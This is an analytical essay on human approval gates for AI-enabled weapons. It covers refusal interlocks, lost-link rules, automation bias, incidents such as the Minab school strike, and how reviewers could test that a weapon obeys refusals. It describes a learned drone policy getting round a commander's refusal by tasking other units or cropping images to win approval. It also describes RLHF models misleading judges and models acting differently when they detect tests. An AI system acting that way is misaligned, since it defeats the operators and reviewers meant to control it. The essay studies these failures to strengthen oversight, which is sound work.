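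The drone may be able to get around the gate by using somebody else's weapon. If the commander refuses to strike the lorry, the drone can still report the lorry's position to an artillery battery whose officer has not heard of her refusal. The drone's gate does not block such reports, and a policy that is rewarded whenever the lorry is destroyed, whoever destroys it, could learn to send them. The risk is larger for a learned system in a command post, because its job is to send messages to other units. Its designers would need a gate on every weapon it can task, or a record of refusals that every crew checks.

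Operating a weapon from a distance removes another safeguard, the ability to shut it down by hand. The 2012 directive let the forces field certain supervised autonomous weapons without senior review if they defended bases or ships with people on them. Scharre explains that the people on site had physical control and could shut the weapon down themselves if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons elsewhere on a network and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An operator 200 kilometres away can't pull out a power cable as a sailor on board could, and has to rely on the weapon's software to act on a shutdown message.

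### Who writes and updates the gate

The gate is not independent of the system it restrains if the same people, tools and update files produce both. If the flight computer downloads new software for the whole drone, a faulty update or an intruder in that computer can replace the gate's program. Engineers can require a separate signature for gate updates, allow them only through a cable on the ground, or put the program in memory that nobody can rewrite. The last option is the safest until somebody finds a bug in the program, because an update cannot fix it.

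When software changes, the directive requires testers to check that critical safety features still work and to identify any change in the weapon's "state transition matrix", a table of which operating states can follow which. For the gate in the example, the states might be locked, approved, armed and released, which gives a table with 16 entries. A reviewer can confirm that no update has added a step straight from locked to released. A learned network has no such table to inspect. The 2012 version specified a regression test, which means rerunning the old tests on the new software, while the 2023 version requires the best available methods. Scharre welcomes this flexibility, though the older, stricter wording would add very little work for something as small as the gate.

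AI systems now write some of this code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction that covers it. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It requires, at a minimum, that people review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The department's components must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review and test it about as rigorously as code that people write. They must also record which models and versions generated or tested the software.

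The developers remain accountable for the result. To Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, this suggests that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly.

The instruction covers firmware, so it should apply to the program in a weapon's gate computer. It exempts software that the department funds as research or as an early prototype, until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The department's components can also apply for exceptions. A team could therefore have an AI system write the first version of a gate without the required review, and would have to review all of it later, when it already worked and people were used to it.

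Human review is a sensible minimum for a short program. But the rule on AI-generated changes does not require the reviewer to come from outside the development team. It is also unclear whether a retrained policy counts as an AI-generated change, because a training program produces the learned values and no person or coding assistant writes them. A separate passage requires performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability, which would cover the policy whether or not its values count as code.

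Another aim of the instruction, reusing existing software by default to save money and deliver faster, works against separation. Reuse is how the flight computer and the gate computer end up with the same date library. The instruction also requires a list of the components in each piece of software, known as a software bill of materials. An engineer who compared the two lists would find the library in both, so the comparison would give reviewers a quick and concrete way to check for independence.

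### When no answer comes

When no answer comes, the gate stays shut, and the drone can circle until its battery runs low, fly home, or land in an empty field. Designers have to choose one of these in advance and tell the commander which to expect, because even a drone flying home is dangerous if it crosses her own lines with a live missile.

The problem is harder when the link fails after the commander has approved a dive. Engineers can make her approval last until it expires or a refusal arrives, or make it lapse whenever the gate stops receiving a regular signal from her console. Suppose she approves 100 dives and would change her mind during 5 of them, and jamming cuts the link in 60, whether or not she would change her mind.

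| Rule for an approval once given | Strikes that go ahead | Strikes she tried to stop | Wanted strikes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts until a refusal arrives | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| It lapses when the link drops | 38 | 0 | 57 |

The rule that respects her change of mind stops 19 wanted strikes for every unwanted one it prevents. Few armies would accept that ratio if an unwanted strike usually meant a wasted drone, but more might if it usually meant killing a family in a car. A force could reasonably use this rule near a town and the other in open country.

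American policy once had an explicit rule about lost links. The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, if communications degraded or failed, from autonomously selecting and engaging targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link in the woodland could not search for another radar.

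The 2012 rule did not require the drone to stop attacking a radar that the commander had already chosen. The rule therefore fits the first row of the table, in which an approval stays in force after the link is lost. If she had seen children on the farm track after the jamming began, the rule would not have helped her stop the attack.

The 2023 version, the latest the Pentagon has published, dropped the sentence about lost communications. Scharre's annotations, which cover the changes he thought most significant, do not mention it. The practical effect may be small. A weapon now counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids senior review, only if it has no mode in which it is meant to function as an autonomous weapon. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so senior officials would have to review it. But engineers now have to work out from the definitions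 what to build, which the old text stated in one sentence.

The directive's more general rule still requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get more input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, the weapon can't get more input, so it must break off. Within the intended time and area, however, the attack satisfies the rule and may continue without contact with the operator. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, so designers cannot treat a lost link as unforeseeable.

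### Jamming and the last 500 metres in Ukraine

Under heavy jamming in Ukraine, a pilot's link to a small attack drone tends to fail near the target, where the jammers are and where hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Armies have mostly responded by moving the final human approval earlier, to a point where the link still works.

With terminal guidance, the operator flies the drone towards the target, marks an object on the screen and hands over control. Software then keeps the object in the centre of the picture until impact. On the Ukrainian Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the handover happens about 500 metres from the target. At 40 metres a second, the drone is under software control for the last 12 or 13 seconds.

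In its study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare, CSIS estimated that drones that do not need constant manual control and a stable link hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for the others. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes between one and two drones on average instead of almost seven. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for better targets. But even if the true gain were half as large, no army would give it up to preserve 12 seconds in which an operator might change her mind.

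| Design | Last human decision | If jamming cuts the link near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted all the way | Up to the last moment before impact | Most drones crash or drift off |
| Terminal guidance | Marking the object, about 500 metres out | The drone finishes the attack |
| No radio link | Before launch | Nothing changes, as there is no link to cut |

With terminal guidance, the operator still decides whether to launch, where to fly, which object to attack and when to hand control to the software. In US terminology the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected the target. The software only has to follow the marked target, which is much easier than finding one.

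The bottom row describes late-2025 versions of the V2U, the Russian drone mentioned earlier that selects its own targets. It navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, so it doesn't need satellite navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day by mid-2025, according to Sheehan's second-hand account, and a group of seven reportedly attacked a civilian area. The later versions had no radio link, so no gate on the drone could have received a refusal after launch. The people who launched them had approved, at most, a search area and a list of things to look for.

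Jamming doesn't always force this choice. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them, and jammers can't disrupt the signal it carries. The fibre limits range, adds weight and sometimes snaps, but it lets the operator watch and steer until impact. A force that wants an operator's refusal to stop a strike may do better to buy fibre than more sophisticated guidance software.

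If the only link is by radio, engineers can still keep the receiver on during the final approach, so that a refusal works whenever the signal gets through. The diving drone described above needs 1.3 seconds to pull out, so a refusal that got through could still stop the attack during about 11 of the 12 or 13 seconds. Engineers can also let the operator attach conditions to her approval that the gate checks without her. The drone might have to break off if the software loses track of the marked object for more than half a second, if the object moves more than 50 metres from where she marked it, or if the attack has not finished within 20 seconds.

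Conditions like these need no link, and a simple program can enforce them with its own clock and position sensor, although it would have to rely on the guidance software to tell whether the object is still in view. They would catch at least some cases in which the tracker slides from a tank to a passing bus, but the gate would still have no way to detect the children the commander could see on the farm track.

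## Does the operator's approval amount to a decision?

An operator's approval amounts to a decision only if she would have refused a bad proposal. The gate computer can check that her signature is valid, but not whether she looked at the picture. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong answer, though how often seems to depend on whether they can check it themselves.

### What a weak check is worth

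Suppose the software in a command post nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong, such as farm lorries that the classifier mistook for radar vehicles. An operator who rejects 20 per cent of the wrong nominations and 2 per cent of the right ones approves 80 wrong strikes and 882 right ones. Of these 962 strikes, 8.3 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent if the operator had approved every nomination.

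| What the operator does | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses 38 at random | 962 | about 96 | 10% |
| Catches 20% of the wrong ones, rejects 2% of the right ones | 962 | 80 | 8.3% |
| Catches 80% of the wrong ones, rejects 2% of the right ones | 902 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catches 80% of the wrong ones, rejects 10% of the right ones | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |

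An army could truthfully claim that a human approved every strike in this table. The 38 refusals are weak evidence that its officers think for themselves unless somebody also finds out which nominations were wrong, because an officer who refused 38 nominations at random would leave the same log.

One officer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can get through 1,000 in about five and a half hours. Checking them more carefully, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

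### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It can lead someone to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

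Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer can be sensible, since the advice was often right, so these measures of the machine's influence don't show how much harm it did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring harm. The researchers ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the survey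 group did so in 9.0 per cent.

Those rates are low partly because the AI's advice was right in about half the rounds, and nobody could be misled in those. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The difference is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did.

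The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was labelled as still being tested (4.6 per cent). In the experiment, the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to it as well-calibrated trust. An officer who gives weight to such a label depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it.

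The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust the bigger problem. This figure is probably too high. The cadets should have faced about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after seeing that the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

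People deferred much more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

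| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final identifications were less accurate than chance, and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. They reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, which is much like a label on a commander's screen.

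These results probably differ from West Point's partly because the cadets could check the advice against the picture, while the drone players had only a memory of it. The drone experiments also counted reversals only in rounds where the robot disagreed. Deferring is reasonable for someone who is 55 per cent sure and believes the machine is better at the task. The participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and because nobody told them whether their answers were right, they had little chance to learn otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military procedure and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

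Experts seem to defer less to automation when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A targeting officer has both expertise and a stake, but her machine may also be accurate. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 300 good nominations in a row, it is hard to seriously consider that the next one might be a school.

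### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the missile system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of favouring the automated settings.

The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). After that accident, the Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second accident, the tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to ready status. He meant this only as preparation, but doing so automatically started an attack.

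The operator seems not to have known that he was making a decision, though ARI offers this as a case of a human ratifying a machine's decision. He needed a control that does nothing but approve strikes, and a launcher that no other control can release. Teaching him to trust computers less would not have helped much.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Unnamed intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the system was known to be wrong in roughly one case in ten. Checking that the target is a man does not catch cases where the software has picked the wrong man.

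The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think reports that checks lasted only seconds were probably wrong. In their account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

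More time might have helped if officers were rushing. But if commanders had decided that a one-in-ten chance of targeting the wrong man was acceptable, an officer could study a name for an hour, estimate the chance of error correctly, and still approve the strike. That would not obviously be a smaller problem than rushing. The available accounts conflict, and outsiders cannot tell how long a typical check took.

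### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, reports that the strike killed 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what follows depends on officials who described it to reporters.

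The clearest failure was in the data. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst reportedly flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The warning therefore never reached the people preparing the strike, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports.

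The role of AI is less clear. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines imagery with other intelligence and, according to the *Washington Post*, helped to generate and rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *The New Indian Express* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

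If the officials are right about Maven, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice. We can therefore infer little about Minab from its fairly reassuring results.

A card index with the same outdated entry could have led to the same strike, so it would be too simple to blame the software alone. But the pace probably mattered. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them. They also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff. Humans may well have kept the final authority over what to attack, as Central Command's chief has said, but that did not prevent the strike on the school.

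### A system that learns what gets approved

None of these cases requires software that has learned to influence its operator, as a drone that earns points only for approved strikes might.

Suppose the drone's learned policy chooses which picture to send. A wide shot shows the radar vehicle with a farmhouse behind it, and simulated operators approve 60 per cent of such requests. A close-up leaves out the farmhouse, and they approve 90 per cent. If the drone earns 10 points for each approved target it destroys, wide shots earn 6 points on average and close-ups earn 9, so training will favour close-ups.

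The harm could be hard to notice. If close-ups led the operator to reject 5 per cent of wrong targets instead of 20 per cent, and 1 per cent of good targets instead of 2 per cent, her approvals would rise from 962 to 986 of the 1,000 nominations. Wrong strikes would rise from 80 to 95. A manager who looked only at approvals might conclude that the crew was learning to trust a good system.

Language models have done something similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. People had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing the judges, but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about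 a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Among other things, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

The result is relevant to a command-post agent that writes up its own nominations, because nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. However, the judges were not officers and the tasks were not military. The result is weaker evidence about a small flight network, which cannot write an argument, though it may be able to choose a camera angle. No comparable study of a targeting system seems to be public.

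Designers can take much of this choice away from the learned system. A short, hand-written program could always send the same set of views, including a wide one, with the time the drone took each picture. The learned system would still affect the pictures by how it flew the drone, but it could no longer crop out the farmhouse.

### When only seconds remain

Some defenders lack the time to decide on each shot, often because of the number of attackers as much as their speed. Suppose a ship detects a small attack drone 2 kilometres away, approaching at 40 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds, so an officer has time to look at it before she approves a shot. If 20 drones arrive together, she has 2.5 seconds for each.

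In automatic mode, the operator makes her real decision earlier, when she turns the mode on and sets its limits. She might allow the system to fire only at objects that approach from the north at more than 300 metres a second, and only for the next 20 minutes. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so the system would not fire at it. It would not fire at slow drones either, so she would need another rule for them, perhaps based on height and size.

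Setting such limits can be a considered decision, provided the operator knows what else is likely to be in the sky. The Tornado was returning to base when the Patriot battery shot it down. A fast jet on its way home can meet almost any criterion used to identify a missile, so the battery's crew needs to know that one is due, and the aircraft needs a working means of identifying itself.

Once the system starts firing, the operator can't meaningfully supervise individual shots at 2.5 seconds each. She may still notice that it is firing at birds or empty water and turn it off before it fires again.

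### Making a hasty approval harder

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond sooner. ARI bases the figure mainly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene and a Canadian report on combat identification. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven seconds.

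Five seconds is easy to enforce, since the gate computer can ignore any approval that arrives sooner, but it is very short. Judging whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm is harder than understanding that a car is about to pull out, and the reported 20-second checks in Gaza were four times as long as the rule would require. ARI accepts that time is necessary but not sufficient. The rule would also need to specify what happens when the operator does not answer. If the weapon fires at the end of the five seconds, the law will have given the operator only a short time to veto the strike, although ARI wants human approval to be the default.

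Independent evidence would probably help more. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. But their own participants had already committed to an answer, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Making the first answer binding, so that a disagreement stops the strike, may work better.

Suppose an operator examines the same 1,000 nominated objects without seeing the machine's label, and accepts 765 of the 900 correct nominations and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. If a strike requires both her blind approval and the machine's, 785 go ahead, and 2.5 per cent of them are wrong. If she may change her mind after seeing the label, and does so as often as the laboratory participants did, about 910 go ahead, and 7.3 per cent are wrong. Making her blind judgment binding therefore prevents about 47 wrong strikes, but it also prevents 79 correct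 ones. That loss would matter to an army, though it could send the disputed cases to another officer instead of dropping them.

The other officer should not have spent months using the same software. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

The evidence must also come from a different source. Ten officers consulting the same database would all have found a military facility at Minab, but a recent photograph might have shown a playground. According to The Yeshiva World's news report *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, though the military has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. Palantir has built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.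 These could help a great deal if they compare old records with new images. But if staff come to treat a lack of warnings as clearance, they will repeat the mistake that officials described to Bloomberg.

Limits on workload conflict with the main reason for buying the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved information around rather than checking it, so the loss of scrutiny may be much smaller than the loss of staff. But at ten minutes per nomination, 20 people working eight-hour shifts can check at most 960 nominations a day, and only if they do nothing else. A force that wants to strike more targets than its officers can examine should have to admit that it is lowering its standard of review.

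Commanders can measure how well the check works by planting test cases, as airport security does when it occasionally shows screeners false images of weapons in luggage. An army could mix 50 nominations it knows to be wrong, such as schools and clinics, into the officers' ordinary work, with the gate set so that none of them can lead to a launch. If the officers catch 10, their estimated catch rate is 20 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. Planting cases also makes wrong nominations more common, which may keep officers alert. It will not reveal much about mistakes that nobody thought to plant, such as a site that everyone wrongly believes to be a barracks.

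### People misidentify targets too

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources. He still thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine decide in close ground combat, where it has to infer what people intend.

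In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A machine with sole authority to fire might not have shot it down.

These are good arguments against letting people select targets alone, but they are much weaker against an approval gate, where the operator can only remove strikes from the machine's list. If she refuses to strike a real radar, the army loses a target and perhaps soldiers to the radar's missiles, but her mistake cannot add a school that the machine did not propose. A rule that the operator and the machine must both agree would have saved the airliner, provided Aegis had the power to withhold the missile.

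A better objection is that a careless human check becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. The operator who catches 20 per cent of errors and rejects 2 per cent of good targets now prevents 2 wrong strikes and blocks about 20 correct ones. Someone who cares only about the number of errors might reasonably remove her, or have her concentrate on the few nominations where the machine's confidence is lowest.

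That calculation depends on knowing that the error rate is 1 per cent where the weapon is operating, and a rate measured in one country's deserts may not hold in another's towns. It also leaves out information she has that the machine lacks. Having both safeguards carries a risk too, because engineers may tolerate more errors if an officer will check, and the officer may check less carefully if the engineers have tested the software.

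## How could a reviewer establish that a weapon obeys a refusal?

Reviewers can use tests to show that a weapon's learned software rarely acts against a refusal. They can't run enough tests to show that the whole weapon almost never does, so they have to rely on the design of the interlock for that. Both kinds of evidence can go out of date when engineers change the weapon.

### What to examine

In the drone that launches missiles, a flight computer runs the learned policy and a gate computer checks approvals. Reviewers could start with the reward specification, meaning the formula for the points and the simulator code that applies it. They need to know whether destroying a target after a refusal ever earned points, and what the drone earned for holding fire. The code may not match the written formula, so they should also replay some training missions and add up the points. For example, code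 meant to reward only authorised strikes might check that the commander had approved something, but not that she had approved the target that was hit.

Next, reviewers need a list of every action the system can take, including steering, radio messages and camera movements. For each action, they trace its possible effects and check whether any could influence the gate or the commander's judgment. To judge whether the interlock is independent, they check whether the two computers share power supplies, parts, software libraries or update keys.

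Reviewers should test how the drone behaves after a refusal in two ways, once with the gate that blocks unauthorised launches working, and once with it bypassed and an inert missile on the launcher. When the gate works, an obedient policy and a disobedient one look much the same from outside. Reviewers should record repeated requests, flights into places where the signal is weak, and messages that pass the target to another unit. They can also run the same mission several times, changing only the commander's answer. If the drone flew behind a hill on 4 per cent of missions after an approval and 12 per cent after a refusal, somebody would need to explain the difference, even if no missile left the launcher.

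Testers can simulate link failure by cutting the signal before the request, before the answer, after an approval and during the attack. They should also delay messages and deliver them in the wrong order. If the commander sends "yes" and then "no" a second later, the "no" may arrive first, and a gate that acts on the last message it receives would then allow the launch.

### What existing reviews require

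Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe a method, and states need not use an outside reviewer or publish the result. The United States is not a party, but its Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

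A weapon could pass a legal review of this kind without obeying refusals. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) endorses the lawyer Alan Schuller's test of whether a learning weapon will comply with humanitarian law with reasonable predictability. If it will, the law requires no further human control while the weapon is in use. Hua would raise the standard from reasonable to optimal predictability, because designers may one day be able to program a weapon to minimise civilian harm. Hua also wants states to reconsider blanket rules that require approval before each attack or the ability to override the weapon at any time, since such rules could lead to civilian deaths.

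This argument has some merit if the machine judges targets better than the operator does. But the operator may refuse because of something the machine can't detect. A legal reviewer also has a good reason to ask whether a late refusal works, because there is a duty to cancel an attack when its target turns out to be civilian.

The directive comes closer to requiring a test of refusals. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A radar that the commander has refused to strike seems to fit that definition. The forces must monitor their weapons, and retest them when necessary, to have "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will keep avoiding unintended engagements. The directive doesn't quantify "sufficient". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for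 overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set, but doesn't contain any thresholds.

It is also less precise about learned software than about the rest of the weapon. The same under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for everything that is not AI, which would include the gate computer. For AI, officials must write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. One of these principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A drone with a working off switch could meet this principle even if it ignored refusals of individual targets.

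| What reviewers should examine | Closest duty in the directive | Gap for learned software |
|---|---|---|
| Reward specification | Auditable methods and data sources | No duty to check what refused targets earned |
| Actions open to the system | Analysis of unanticipated behaviour | No duty to list the ways of affecting the gate |
| Interlock's independence | Safety and anti-tamper design | No clear duty to test the gate against the weapon's own policy |
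| Behaviour after a refusal | Tests for unintended engagements | No set number of refusals, and no test with the gate bypassed |
| Behaviour when the link fails | Realistic tests against enemy countermeasures | No rule on whether an earlier approval lapses |

The directive allows a test team to fill all of these gaps but does not require it to.

### How many refusals are enough?

Suppose testers refuse n strikes and the weapon obeys every time. If the weapon really ignores a share p of refusals, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another, the chance of such a clean record is

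(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any weapon with a higher failure rate than 3/n would have had less than a one in twenty chance of passing.

To show that a weapon disobeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 refusals, testers need about 3,000 refusals without a failure. If operators refuse 5 per cent of requests, testers must run about 60,000 simulated engagements.

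| Failure rate to rule out | Refusals needed, all obeyed | Engagements if operators refuse 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 60 million |

Testers could save time by refusing every request, so that 3,000 engagements would be enough. This is reasonable for testing the gate, whose program treats all refusals alike, but less reliable for testing the learned policy. Commanders tend to refuse when a farmhouse or a column of refugees is near the target, and the policy may behave differently in those scenes than in an empty wood where a script has refused the strike.

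Testers who decide beforehand to tolerate one failure need a larger sample, about 4,700 refusals, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier refusals tested a different policy.

### Why a rate of one in a million needs a different argument

At 20 test flights a day, with one refusal per flight, testing 3 million refusals would take more than 400 years. A simulator could run them much faster, since the dogfighting programs on the X-62A trained on billions of simulated fights. But this would measure the failure rate of the simulated weapon, which may differ from that of the real one.

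Suppose there is 1 chance in 100 that the simulator leaves out something that makes the real drone ignore 1 refusal in 1,000. That possibility alone adds

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the rate the testers were trying to establish. Another 3 million simulated refusals wouldn't reduce it, because they would leave out the same thing.

The interlock avoids this problem because testers can measure its failure rate separately from the policy's. If the policy requests a launch after at most 1 refusal in 1,000, and the interlock wrongly allows at most 1 in 1,000 of those requests, the weapon launches against orders at most once in a million refusals. The interlock is quick to test because it needs no flights. Bench equipment can send it 50 invalid requests a second, or 3 million in about 17 hours.

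The second figure has to hold for the requests that this policy makes in flight, with everything else on the drone running. A gate computer on a bench has a steady power supply, so it would pass all 3 million trials even if the fin motors could make it restart in the air. The reviewers therefore need reasons to think that the policy can't affect the gate, such as a separate battery and a program short enough to read. The claim of a very low failure rate depends on those reasons, and testing can show that one of them is wrong.

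### What makes test results weaker than they look

The simplest problem is that repeated runs of a scenario may not be independent. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the weapon obeys all 3,000 refusals. If the result depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the details that vary between runs, the testers have only about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the rate of disobedience is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

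Combat may also contain a different mix of refusals from the tests. Suppose the drone obeyed every refusal in testing, 2,900 while it was circling and 100 during the final dive. For the dives alone, the upper bound on the rate of ignored refusals is 3 per cent. A drone that ignored 2 per cent of refusals during a dive would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 100 trials. If three in ten combat refusals came during a dive, that drone would ignore at least 0.6 per cent of refusals overall, six times the 0.1 per cent bound that the testers reported. Testers should therefore test rare and difficult refusals far more often than they occur in ordinary missions, and report the results for each kind separately.

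Retraining the learned policy after approval makes its earlier tests out of date, even if the new version scores better on everything the engineers measured. Most of the evidence about the gate still holds, because retraining doesn't alter the gate's wiring or program. Engineers can have the gate stay locked unless the digital fingerprint of the policy's file matches that of the version the reviewers approved, so that a crew can't accidentally fly with an unreviewed update.

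A system may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Langlois and Everitt's learner behaved well only in the supervisor's simulation, and it didn't need to understand what a test was to do so. A flight network could respond to an equally simple cue. If every refusal in training and testing arrived exactly two seconds after the request, the network might have learned to hold fire only when the answer takes two seconds.

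Researchers found in 2025 that the best language models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could, and developers have continued to report the problem in 2026. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. But Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty could depend heavily on what it had learned about its grader, which is a reason to worry because a reviewer is also a grader.

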